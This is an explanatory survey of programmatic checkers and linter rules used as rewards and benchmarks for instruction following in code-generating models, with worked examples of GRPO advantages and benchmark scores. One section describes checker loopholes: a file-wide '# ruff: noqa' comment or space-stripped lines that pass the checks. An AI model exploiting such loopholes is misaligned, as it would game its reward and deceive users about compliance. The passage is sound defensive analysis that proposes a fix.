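# Programmatic checkers as rewards for instruction following in code-generating language models

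## What a checker tests and how its verdict becomes a reward

People who ask a language model for code often add requirements about its form, such as which names it must use, how many branches it may contain, and which libraries it must not use. A programmatic checker is a small deterministic program that tests whether a piece of code meets one such requirement, or constraint, and returns pass or fail. Researchers first used checkers to measure how well models follow instructions. They now also use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving each of its answers a numerical score and making high-scoring answers more likely.

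Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, defines a variable named `best`, and uses exactly one `if` statement. The first requirement is the task and the other two are constraints. A model could reply with a function whose whole body is `return max(a, b)`, which does the task but breaks both constraints. A functional test calls the function with, say, 3 and 5 and checks that it returns 5. A correct function that meets the constraints would return the same value for every pair of numbers, so no number of these tests can distinguish the two functions, which differ only in their source code.

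Searching the source as plain text doesn't get very far. The letters "if" turn up inside a variable called `diff`, and "best" might appear only in a comment. A more reliable way is to parse the code first, which turns the text into a syntax tree (often AST, for abstract syntax tree) with one node for each assignment, loop, condition and so on. Here is a four-line function that satisfies the whole request:

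```python
def larger(a, b):
    best = a
    if b > best: best = b
    return best
```

And here is its tree, slightly simplified, with the node names from the Python documentation's *ast* page:

```
Module
└─ FunctionDef: larger(a, b)
   ├─ Assign
   │  ├─ target: Name best (Store)
   │  └─ value:  Name a (Load)
   ├─ If
   │  ├─ test: Compare
   │  │  ├─ left:  Name b (Load)
   │  │  ├─ op:    Gt
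   │  │  └─ right: Name best (Load)
   │  └─ body: Assign
   │     ├─ target: Name best (Store)
   │     └─ value:  Name b (Load)
   └─ Return
      └─ value: Name best (Load)
```

`Store` marks a name that receives a value and `Load` marks a name that the code only reads, so the tree distinguishes defining `best` from mentioning it. A checker for the first constraint visits every node and looks for an assignment whose target is the name `best`. A checker for the second counts the `If` nodes and compares the total with one, but it misses the one-line form `a if b else c`, which has its own node type. Both checkers are static analysis because neither runs the code. Both constraints are realistic. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes templates for both in its starting library of 27.

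Functional tests and checkers can disagree in either direction:

| Body of the function | Functional tests | Defines `best` | Exactly one `if` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(a, b)` | pass | fail | fail |
| `best = max(a, b)`, then `return best` | pass | pass | fail |
| The four-line function above | pass | pass | pass |
| The same with `<` in place of `>` | fail | pass | pass |

The last function has the correct form even though it returns the smaller number. Code can pass a checker even if it can't run, because some text parses into a valid tree but fails to compile. The Python documentation gives the example of `return 42` outside a function. So anyone who wants working code in the requested form needs both kinds of test.

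A model can pass functional tests much more often than it meets the constraints. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 530 Python problems with functional tests and syntax-tree checkers. On problems with one to three constraints, the small open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite passed the functional tests 78% of the time and met all the constraints 20% of the time.

A third way to get a verdict is to show another language model the code and the constraint and ask whether the code complies. Such an LLM judge can handle constraints that nobody knows how to check with a program, such as "The code must be elegant", which Huang and colleagues exclude from their benchmark as unverifiable. But the judge also makes mistakes, mostly about broken constraints. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 842 instructions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the judge finds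 most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. For constraints that the response had followed, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.909 and people scored 0.923. For broken constraints, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.681 and people scored 0.744. The benchmark deliberately includes constraints that a program cannot check, so these scores probably understate how well a judge would count `if` statements, though there is little reason to use a judge for something a program can count.

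A checker can test only the model's output, not how the model produced it, however carefully the checker is programmed. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. A model that skimmed the files may produce the same text as one that followed the instruction.

### Two ways to count

When problems have several constraints each, the instruction-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that the model met, and the prompt-level pass rate is the share of problems on which it met every constraint. Suppose three problems have two, two and six constraints, and a model meets two, one and three of them. Its instruction-level rate is 60%, because it met 6 of 10 constraints, and its prompt-level rate is 33%, because it met every constraint only on the first problem. Huang and colleagues instead calculate the instruction-level rate by taking the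 share within each problem and averaging over problems, which would give 67% in this example.

The gap between the instruction-level and prompt-level rates grows quickly with the number of constraints. If a model meets each constraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it meets both of two constraints 81% of the time but all of seven only 48% of the time. Real models behave roughly like this. On problems with seven or more constraints in the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 met 92% of the constraints on average and all of them on 49% of the problems. The prompt-level rate is closer to what a user cares about, at least if the user meant every rule, but the instruction-level rate shows gradual progress better. The same trade-off applies when either rate is used as a reward.

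### From score to reward

Both rates come from work on ordinary text. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words, mentioning a keyword at least three times, using no commas, or answering in JSON. They argued that human evaluation is slow and hard to reproduce, and that a model used as evaluator may be wrong. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. The gap is modest because most prompts contained only a few instructions.

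Even these simple checks could fail a correct response. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, an exact string comparison fails it. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which runs each check on eight versions of the response and accepts it if any version passes. The versions cover every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line. Zhou and colleagues noted that this reduces false fails but can introduce false passes, since removing a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

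A program that can sort good responses from bad ones can also select training data. In *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new instructions, a verification function for each, and test cases for the functions, and kept only the combinations that agreed with each other well enough. They used responses that passed as examples to imitate, and pairs of one passing and one failing response for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the passing one.

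The most direct way to use a checker is to reward the model for passing. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tülu 3* and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. At the time, rewards usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function. A response earned 10 points if it passed and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other 14,973 were ordinary requests with IFEval-type constraints.

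IFEval scores rose slightly, from 81.1 to 82.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 82.6 to 83.2 for the one with 70 billion. Some 8-billion runs reached 84.8, but they tended to get worse at other things. The training constraints came from the same list of types as the test, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models follow new types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* later found that most models had indeed overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks. In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues added the reward model's scores to the verified reward when training on school mathematics, which made the results noisier but no better.

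### Why the answers have to disagree

RLVR specifies where the reward comes from and leaves open how the training algorithm uses it. Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and uses the group's own average as the estimate. (The rewards there still came from a learned reward model, so the combination of GRPO with a programmatic check came later.) For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

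$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of $A_i$.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the request for the larger number. Two pass every check and get reward 1, and the other six get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update therefore moves the model towards what the two passing answers share and the other six lack. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more: a single pass among eight would get +2.65, while each of four passes would get only +1. There is some dispute over whether this is desirable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*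 (2025) describes the division as a bias towards prompts on which the answers hardly vary, but notes that dropping it reduces the weight of hard prompts with only a few successes, which may be valuable to learn from.

Now suppose all eight answers pass. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined, so implementations set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The same happens if all eight fail. GRPO learns only by comparing answers within a group, and eight equal scores give no basis for preferring one answer over another. If the model never defines `best`, these rewards therefore don't train it to do so.

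How often a group is unanimous depends on how hard the prompt is for the model. If each answer passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the silent-group rate. For groups of eight, the rate is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, 43% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and 92% when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. A model that gets better at its training prompts therefore learns less and less from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because the other training curves can look healthy after learning has stopped.

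If the algorithm makes several passes over the same batch of answers, groups with equal scores can still affect training by pulling the model back towards the state it was in when it wrote those answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO did substantially worse in this setting when it skipped these groups. They may therefore stabilize training, even though they don't show the model which answers are better.

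*DAPO* (2025) replaces groups whose responses all pass or all fail, sampling more prompts until every group in the batch has at least one pass and one fail. In its experiments on competition mathematics, with several other changes already in place, adding this step raised the score on the AIME 2024 exam from 42 to 50.

The other remedy is a reward with more than two values, which suits constraints better than mathematics answers because a response can meet some of the constraints. If a prompt has seven constraints and the model meets each one half the time, independently, about 94% of groups of eight responses will contain no perfect answer. When only perfect answers earn a reward, those groups provide no training signal. If the reward is instead the fraction of constraints met, all eight responses will receive the same reward in fewer than one group in ten thousand. Huang and colleagues,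 who train with GRPO in groups of eight, use such a fraction together with the result of the functional tests.

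## Benchmarks for instructions about code, and who should judge them (2025)

IFEval tested instructions about prose, and in 2025 several groups built counterparts for code. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) was the earliest of the four main ones, appearing in February. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced MultiCodeIF, and *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed in July, and *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) in December. All four pair programming tasks with constraints, but they differ a lot in who or what decides whether the code complies.

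| | CodeIF | MultiCodeIF | IFEvalCode | CIFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,200 | 2,021 | 810, each in English and Chinese | 1,000 |
| Programming languages | C++, Go, Java, Python | 14 by its own count, though it lists 15 | C#, C++, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Shell, TypeScript | Python |
| Constraints per task | about 13 | one in 1,526 tasks, two to four in the other 495 | 2 to 15 | about 7 |
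| Verdict on constraints | GPT-4 | checkers for 16 types, GPT-4 Turbo for 11 | a check function for each problem | GPT-4o mini |
| Verdict on whether the code works | none | none | functional tests | GPT-4o mini |

The sample and language counts for IFEvalCode differ between versions of the paper. The figures here come from the second version, which counts 1,620 samples because each of the 810 problems appears in two human languages.

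### What the constraints look like

CodeIF has 50 constraint templates, such as "Your code should define a variable named {variable_name}". GPT-4 fitted a selection of them to each programming task and removed contradictions. One task, with 14 constraints, is to write a C++ cache that discards the least recently used item when full. The answer may not exceed 50 lines, must use a `for` loop and no `while`, must define a variable `cacheSize` of type `size_t`, and must contain a class `LRUCache` with methods called `size`, `add` and `get`.

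Some of these depend on others, since `cacheSize` can't have the right type if it doesn't exist. Yan and colleagues therefore added a stricter version of the average share of constraints met. For a problem $i$ with $n_i$ constraints it is

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} r_{i,j}\prod_{k \in D_{i,j}} r_{i,k}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the code meets constraint $j$ and 0 if not, and $D_{i,j}$ is the set of constraints that $j$ depends on. A constraint earns credit only if all its prerequisites hold. DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.1% on the ordinary average and 76.4% on this one. A further score takes the longest unbroken run of constraints met, which is harder to interpret because it depends on the order in which the list happens to present them.

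MultiCodeIF covers more kinds of requirement, with 27 types of constraint in 9 categories that range from naming and indentation to algorithms, readability and fit with existing code. A typical constraint is to use a binary search tree. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the tasks from more than 1,400 snippets of real code. It first gave each task one constraint, then added more one at a time.

Six computer science graduates prepared the problems in IFEvalCode from code and documentation found online. Typical constraints require camelCase names or forbid recursion. The graduates also dropped problems that half of a group of leading models could already solve, so low scores on this benchmark partly reflect that selection.

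CIFE's constraints are closer to what a developer might write in a project brief. GPT-4o mini extracted the requirements already present in a task, proposed new ones, and filtered the combined list with human help. For an inventory-management web service, the final list includes returning JSON from every endpoint, using the right HTTP status codes, and validating inputs to prevent injection attacks.

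In CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues define a constraint as a requirement on how code is written *or behaves*, a broader definition than the other benchmarks usually use. An ordinary functional test could check one of their examples, "Round the final output to 2 decimal places". CIFE scores therefore partly reflect how well the code performs the task itself.

*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests instruction following in interactive Python programming, where requirements arrive over several turns of a conversation. PACIFIC (2025) generates problems in which a model must follow a sequence of instructions and work out the result without running any code, so a program only has to compare the final answer with the expected one.

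### Who gives the verdict

In CodeIF, GPT-4 receives the task, the list of constraints and the code, and returns a "Yes" or "No" for each constraint. Using a model as the judge is a bit surprising, because nearly all 50 templates describe things that a program could count or look up. One advantage is probably that the same prompt works for all four programming languages, whereas checkers would need a parser and a set of rules for each language.

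A judge can also handle loosely worded constraints. The cache task requires an interface named `CacheInterface`, but standard C++ has no `interface` keyword, so programmers use a class that leaves its methods for other classes to implement. Someone has to write that convention into a checker, whereas GPT-4's training data presumably includes many examples of it.

MultiCodeIF splits the judging between programs and GPT-4 Turbo by constraint type. Programs check parameter and return types, the programming language and its version, library calls, data structures, naming, indentation, braces and comments. They use Tree-sitter, which builds syntax trees for many languages, and Guesslang, which identifies the programming language of a text. GPT-4 Turbo judges the permitted range of a parameter or return value, algorithms and their complexity, readability, and whether the code suits a scenario or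 follows an example.

The division between the two groups is debatable in places. The judge checks whether the code uses the Flask web framework, although the import statements would be enough to tell in most cases. Static analysis checks whether a list stays within 100 elements, although a list can grow while the program runs, and static analysis generally can't determine by how much.

IFEvalCode uses two test functions per problem instead of a judge. Both run in a sandbox, where one checks whether the code produces correct results and the other checks whether it meets the constraints. The constraint function is specific to its problem, so it doesn't have to handle every program to which, say, a naming rule might apply. However, somebody has to get hundreds of separate functions right. Each constraint function returns a single result for all of its problem's constraints, so the published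 adherence score is a prompt-level rate.

Yang and colleagues used the same design to make training data, but had a model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write the questions and both test functions. In one variant, the model wrote an answer first and then listed constraints that the answer already met, which avoids impossible requests. They kept only examples whose answers passed both functions. Training the same model to imitate these answers raised its correctness from 29.9% to 40.3% and its adherence from 20.7% to 34.2%.

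CIFE is at the other extreme and uses GPT-4o mini for both verdicts. To judge correctness, the model reads the code and labels it completely correct, partially correct or wrong. Gunnu and colleagues argue that predefined tests don't scale to open-ended tasks and can't assess code that won't run on its own. This argument is reasonable for a web service with no test suite but much weaker for a function that sorts a list, and CIFE contains both kinds of task.

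### The scores

All of these scores come from models dating from 2023 to late 2025. Better models have since replaced them, so the patterns in the scores are more useful than the exact values.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest prompt-level pass rate in CodeIF, meeting every constraint on 44.4% of tasks. DeepSeek-V3 did so on 41.4% of tasks but met a larger share of the constraints on average (82.1% against Claude's 72.7%).

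These figures also imply that the missed constraints must be concentrated in certain answers. If a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each of 13 constraints, it would meet all of them on only about 8% of tasks. On the tasks where Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed at least one constraint, it met only about half of them. Some answers may have missed many constraints for a single reason, such as reaching the length limit. GPT-4, which judges the whole list at once, may also tend to mark down every item in an answer that looks bad.

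MultiCodeIF reports lower compliance on tasks that look easier. When each task had one constraint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 63.0% of the time and the small model Qwen3-1.7B 44.8%. Compliance varied most on code quality, which the judge scores, ranging from 2% for Qwen3-1.7B to 67% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark's abstract also reports compliance falling from 54.5% to 18.8% as constraints accumulate, but that result is only for GPT-4o on data-structure constraints, going from one constraint to four.

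MultiCodeIF also tests feeding the verdicts back to the model. When an answer failed, the model received its code with a note of the broken constraint and a request for a new version. After four rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved from 63.0% to 83.4% and GPT-4o from 62.1% to 78.6%. Some of this gain would have come from repeated attempts alone, because only failing answers got another try and the same evaluation decided when to stop. Still, the first round added about eight percentage points for each model, which suggests that models can often act on a specific complaint.

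CIFE has the highest scores. OpenAI's o3-mini met 96.7% of constraints on average and all of them on 84.0% of tasks, compared with 92.4% and 65.6% for GPT-4o. The abstract says strong models meet every constraint on 39–66% of tasks, but that range leaves out o3-mini. Gunnu and colleagues also report how often an answer is completely correct and meets every constraint, which is probably what a user cares about most. The rate was 72.0% for o3-mini and 47.9% for GPT-4o. Security and optimisation constraints were the hardest. In one example, a model wrote a working registration service that stored passwords in plain text, although the prompt required it to hash them.

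On the English problems in IFEvalCode, GPT-4.1 wrote correct code 36.8% of the time and followed the constraints 23.0% of the time. Most of the larger models also scored higher on correctness than on following constraints, and Yang and colleagues conclude that controlling the form of code is harder for models than getting it to work. However, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini have identical scores on the English problems, to the decimal, in all eight programming languages. This is very unlikely to be a real result, so some of the underlying data needs caution.

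In Inspect Evals' *IFEvalCode*, a public reimplementation, GPT-4o mini scored 30.4% for correctness and 22.0% for adherence, close to the original's 29.5% and 21.2%. This is good evidence that a benchmark scored by programs is repeatable. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro reached 55.5% correctness and 34.0% adherence on a sample of 200 problems, and met both criteria on 23.5% of them.

The results by language are less reassuring. In Python, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64% on both correctness and adherence. In C++, it scored 60% on correctness but 0% on adherence, as none of its 25 answers passed the constraint check. The eleven closed models in the original paper scored between 4% and 9% on C++ adherence in English. Many of the C++ check functions probably reject code that a reader would accept, though the C++ constraints may instead be much harder.

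The benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether reasoning before answering helps. In CIFE, the reasoning version of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B met every constraint on 44.9% of tasks, up from 39.3% for the ordinary version. In IFEvalCode, on the Chinese problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised correctness from 27.3% to 33.1% but cut adherence from 23.7% to 5.7%. A real effect that large would be surprising, and the drop may have occurred because the check functions received the model's reasoning text along with its code, which would violate a length limit or keyword ban. The same mistake would have little effect on a judge's scores, since a judge can usually tell which part is the answer.

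### Judge or checker

The case for judges rests mainly on their agreement with people. Gunnu and colleagues had two professional developers assess a random sample of the verdicts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two assessors agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For constraint adherence, kappa was 0.83 between GPT-4o mini and the developers and 0.84 between the two developers, which suggests that the model judges adherence about as well as another person would.

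That is strong agreement, but the prompt-level rate is much less certain than the kappa suggests, because small errors add up when a task has many constraints. If the judge and a developer each find 90% of constraints met, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean they actually agree about 97% of the time. With seven constraints per task and independent disagreements, they would differ on at least one constraint in about a fifth of tasks. Two developers would differ nearly as often.

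The agreement study also covers only adherence and constraint quality, not the judge's verdicts on whether code works. GPT-4o mini helped write and filter the constraints that it later judged, and this probably favoured constraints it can easily assess.

Yan and colleagues make a similar argument for GPT-4, saying that splitting requirements into small yes-or-no items leaves little room for subjectivity. On 150 examples, they report a correlation of 0.87 between GPT-4 and human experts, compared with 0.85 between the experts. Correlation is a weaker measure for this purpose because, if it compares total scores per task, it can stay high even when the judge is consistently more lenient than the people.

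Judges also cost more than checkers. Scoring 35 models on CodeIF's 1,200 tasks takes 42,000 calls to GPT-4, and nobody can repeat the scoring exactly once OpenAI withdraws that version. A checker costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict as long as the code and the parser don't change. But it can make the same mistake every time, as the C++ results suggest, so checkers need to be compared with human verdicts as much as judges do.

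Which method is better depends on the constraint. One of CodeIF's templates is "Your code lines should not exceed {characters_num} characters." Language models process text in chunks of several characters, so a judge has to estimate whether a line has 80 characters or 81. A program can count them. CIFE, on the other hand, has the constraint "Comment each function explaining its purpose and logic clearly." The nearest thing a simple checker can test is whether each function has a docstring, which is Python's built-in form of description. Here are checkers for both:

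```python
import ast

def lines_fit(code, limit):
    return all(len(line) <= limit for line in code.splitlines())

def functions_documented(code):
    nodes = ast.walk(ast.parse(code))
    return all(ast.get_docstring(n) for n in nodes
               if isinstance(n, ast.FunctionDef))
```

The first checker fully verifies its constraint. The second passes a function whose docstring is only "Function." and fails one with excellent comments but no docstring, because Python's syntax tree omits comments. A judge would handle both cases better. Reading comments and requiring a minimum length would improve the checker, but it still couldn't test whether the function is explained "clearly".

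Other constraints suit neither method very well. CIFE includes a requirement that a solution run in O(n log n) time, which means its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of its input. No program can determine this for all code, and a judge can overlook a slow library call inside a loop. Timing the code on larger and larger inputs would give some evidence.

MultiCodeIF's division of labour seems roughly right for evaluation, even if it assigns some types of instruction to the wrong method. Gunnu and colleagues themselves list combining judges with static and dynamic analysis as future work. CodeIF's use of GPT-4 to judge line lengths and variable names is harder to defend on accuracy, though it saved the developers from writing checkers for four languages. The work of writing checkers is the main practical obstacle to using them more widely. Linters, which report breaches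 of a fixed set of coding rules, already provide some of the checks needed, and VeriCode drew on them in October 2025.

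## Linter rules used as checkers (October 2025)

Python developers were writing and debugging automatic checks on the form of code long before anyone needed them to test language models. Astral's linter Ruff has more than 800 such rules. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, turned some of them into VeriCode, a collection of 30 constraint templates, each with its own checker. In their October 2025 preprint, they called the work Vibe Checker, after "vibe coding", in which a user keeps asking a model for changes until the code feels right. They renamed both the paper and its benchmark SWE-IF for the ICML 2026 conference.

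To reduce 800 rules to 30 constraints, they first discarded rules that had little to do with what users ask for. They then tried the remaining rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash and dropped any that the model followed more than 90% of the time with no loss on functional tests. The final constraints cover coding style, logic, documentation, error handling and library use. Ruff checks 27 of them, and the checkers for the other three read the syntax tree or use regular expressions.

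The second filter makes the benchmark harder than one built from randomly selected linter rules. It probably also puts Gemini 2.5 Flash at a slight disadvantage, because the filter would have removed rules that this model followed easily but others didn't.

### How the checkers run

Most templates have a parameter that makes them stricter or looser. Here are three of them:

| What the user asks for | Parameter and default | Ruff rule |
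|---|---|---|
| No line longer than a given length | 79 characters | E501 |
| No function with more than a given number of branches | 2 branches | PLR0912 |
| Docstrings in a given convention | PEP 257 (or Google, NumPy) | the whole D family |

The checker for the second constraint passes the model's code to Ruff with a command like this one:

```
ruff check - --select PLR0912 --config "lint.pylint.max-branches=2" --no-fix
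```

Ruff then applies only that rule. If it finds no violations, it exits with code 0 and the checker returns a pass. If it exits with any other code or crashes, the checker returns a fail.

According to Astral's *too-many-branches (PLR0912)*, the rule exists because functions with many branches are hard to understand and maintain. It counts `if`, `elif` and `else` branches, `for` loops, `try`-`except` clauses and `match`-`case` statements, and by default it allows 12 of them. VeriCode allows 2, and Zhong and colleagues recommend values from 2 to 4 for short problems. That is tight enough to exclude a lot of ordinary code:

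```python
def count_signs(numbers):
    positive = other = 0
    for n in numbers:      # branch 1
        if n > 0:          # branch 2
            positive += 1
        else:              # branch 3
            other += 1
    return positive, other
```

I would be hard to call this function difficult to understand, but it fails. The checker is as reliable with a limit of 2 as with a limit of 12. What changes is how well the constraint matches the reason for having the rule. (Other checkers count branches differently, so the same limit can mean different things in different benchmarks.)

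### Established rules and invented ones

The main advantage of a linter rule is that many people have already used it. Users of a popular linter run into edge cases and report them, while someone writing a new checker for a benchmark has to anticipate them alone. Linter rules also describe things that at least some developers want. The approach extends to other languages, since JavaScript has ESLint and Java has Checkstyle.

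Ruff is also very fast, which matters for a reward because training requires checking every answer the model samples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind IFEvalCode, timed five linters on 1,000 GitHub projects in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*. Ruff took between 5 milliseconds and about a second per project, while Pylint could take more than 1,000 seconds with all its rules switched on. They also found that 296 of Ruff's 863 rules have an equivalent in at least one of the other four linters, so for about a third of the rules, a second linter could help find Ruff's mistakes.

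The same study surveyed 3,094 projects and found that users of Ruff, Pylint and Flake8 mostly agree on which rules to switch off, and that these are mainly style rules. A model that learned to follow every established style rule would therefore follow some that many developers reject.

A linter also has a fixed set of rules. No style guide requires a variable called `best` or exactly one `if`, so Ruff has no rule for either. Huang and colleagues wrote their own templates for such requests, with parameters that let the same template require that a variable exists or that it doesn't. Users who need code to fit into an existing program often care about a particular name. These constraints also add variety to the training. With only 30 templates, a model could learn those 30 and little else, as seems to have happened with IFEval's 25 types of instruction.

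A third option is to start from the changes that developers prefer, as *CodeAlignBench* (2025) did in the same month as VeriCode. Each type of instruction in it can have either a rule-based checker or an LLM judge. When an instruction is a follow-up to code the model has already written, the checker receives both the old and new versions, so it can test whether the code changed in the requested way. VeriCode's checkers can't do this because they receive only the final code.

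### Where the rule and the request differ

A linter rule may have exceptions that the user's request doesn't mention. VeriCode's prompt for line length applies to all lines, but Astral's *line-too-long (E501)* explains that the rule ignores lines with no spaces between their characters and lines ending in a web address that starts before the limit. These exceptions are sensible for human programmers, who can't always break such lines, but they also let a very long assignment pass if the model removes all its spaces.

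Comments are a bigger loophole. All five linters in the study by Yang and colleagues let programmers configure them from inside the code, for example to exempt a line from a rule. In Ruff, the comment `# ruff: noqa` exempts a whole file. The function that VeriCode uses to call Ruff, at least as printed in the paper, doesn't override such comments, so adding this line should be enough to pass all 27 Ruff-based checkers. A model is unlikely to add it during an ordinary evaluation, but training with these checkers as a reward would encourage it, so anyone who does this should first add Ruff's `--ignore-noqa` option.

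Many of the constraints are also prohibitions, which code can satisfy even when the constraint had no effect on the model. One problem in the released dataset, *SWE IF*, asks for a function that zips the files in a directory. Its constraint is to use Python's `OSError` exception and not older aliases such as `IOError`. The reference solution raises a different exception, `FileNotFoundError`, and passes although its author never saw the constraint. Some passes on this benchmark must happen the same way. *CodeAlignBench* has a separate function for each instruction that checks whether the instruction applies, which is a reasonable way to reduce the problem.

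### The benchmark

SWE-IF adds five VeriCode constraints to each of 2,195 existing problems. Of these problems, 1,140 come from BigCodeBench, which tests everyday programming with common libraries, and 1,055 from LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests. A language model chose constraints that suited each problem and didn't contradict each other. Two members of the team then reviewed 500 of the choices and found all of them relevant and free of conflicts.

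That review doesn't show that every problem still has a solution. The dataset keeps BigCodeBench's original reference solutions, which weren't written to satisfy the constraints. One problem asks for a function that splits a CSV file into pieces and shuffles the rows of each, with at most two branches per function. The reference solution has two `if` statements and a `try` block, so it breaks the limit. A model could probably meet the limit by moving some of the work into helper functions, but the dataset contains no program that does so.

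Zhong and colleagues tested 31 models in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the problem and all the constraints at once. In the multi-turn setting, it first solves the problem without constraints, then receives one constraint per turn and revises its code each time. A system prompt requires the whole solution to be in the first code block of the response, so explanations around the code don't affect the checkers. They report LiveCodeBench results for only 24 models, because the others failed to return a complete answer too often.

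With five constraints in a single turn, Claude 4 Opus had the best prompt-level pass rate on BigCodeBench, at 46.75%, and GPT-5 had the best on LiveCodeBench, at 40.95%. Newer models would probably do better than these 2025 models.

The failures look much closer to independent than those in CodeIF did. Claude 4 Opus met 85.6% of the individual constraints on BigCodeBench. If its failures were independent, it would meet all five constraints on 46.0% of problems, which is almost exactly what it did. A possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4 judged each answer in CodeIF as a whole, while each VeriCode checker produces its result separately.

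Documentation was the hardest category. Seven leading models met between 52% and 81% of these constraints on BigCodeBench, compared with at least 96% for error handling and library use. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models are good at constraints that involve a specific, local piece of code. That may be right, but the categories also differ in how much a single constraint requires. To follow a docstring convention, a program must satisfy a family of Ruff rules for every function, and one missing full stop can make it fail. The `OSError` constraint is a single rule, and most programs contain no code that could break it.

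Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 96% in two of the categories, even though the filter was meant to remove constraints that were easy for it. A constraint could remain after filtering if following it lowered the functional score, and at least one of the library constraints is known to have this effect.

### Functional regression

Constraints can make a model worse at the task itself. Zhong and colleagues measure this by *functional regression*, the relative fall in functional test success when constraints are added to the prompt. If $S_0$ is the share of problems solved without constraints and $S_k$ the share solved with $k$ of them, then

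$$\mathrm{FR}_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

For example, o4-mini solved 80.95% of the LiveCodeBench problems without constraints and about 71.0% with five constraints in a single turn. Its functional regression is therefore (80.95 − 71.0) / 80.95, or 12.3%.

Because the measure is relative, a small drop can look large for a weak model. Claude 3 Haiku had a regression of 30% on the same problems, but its score fell only from 22% to 15%, fewer percentage points than o4-mini lost. The regression can also be negative. GPT-4o mini solved more LiveCodeBench problems with five constraints than with none, and Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on BigCodeBench with constraints than without.

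Small regressions should be interpreted cautiously. Scores were stable across five repeated runs of the Gemini models on BigCodeBench, with standard deviations mostly below 0.35 percentage points. But every run used the same problems, so the runs don't show how much the results would change with a different set. Claude 4 Opus's improvement is a net gain of about 12 problems out of 1,140.

There are at least three different reasons why the score might fall, and the measure doesn't separate them. The model may be distracted by the extra instructions. The constraint may rule out the easiest solution, as a limit of two local variables often will. Or the functional tests may be incompatible with the constraint. VeriCode's own notes give an example of the last kind: one template requires Python's `pathlib` module in place of the built-in `open()`, and some tests replace `open()` with a fake version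 so that no real file is needed. Code that follows the constraint then looks for a real file and fails. The notes advise against using the template on code that calls `open()`, but at least one BigCodeBench problem in the dataset combines the two. (The tests for that problem appear to create real files, so it may do no harm there.)

### All at once or one at a time

The averages over all models show a trade-off between the two settings. These are the results with five constraints:

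| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, functional regression | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| BigCodeBench, prompt-level pass rate | 23.5% | 28.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, functional regression | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, prompt-level pass rate | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Models followed more constraints when they received them one at a time, but they also broke more of the code. Perhaps each revision lets a model fix one specific thing but also gives it a chance to damage something else. GPT-5 had the best prompt-level rates in the multi-turn setting, with 48.5% on BigCodeBench and 50.1% on LiveCodeBench.

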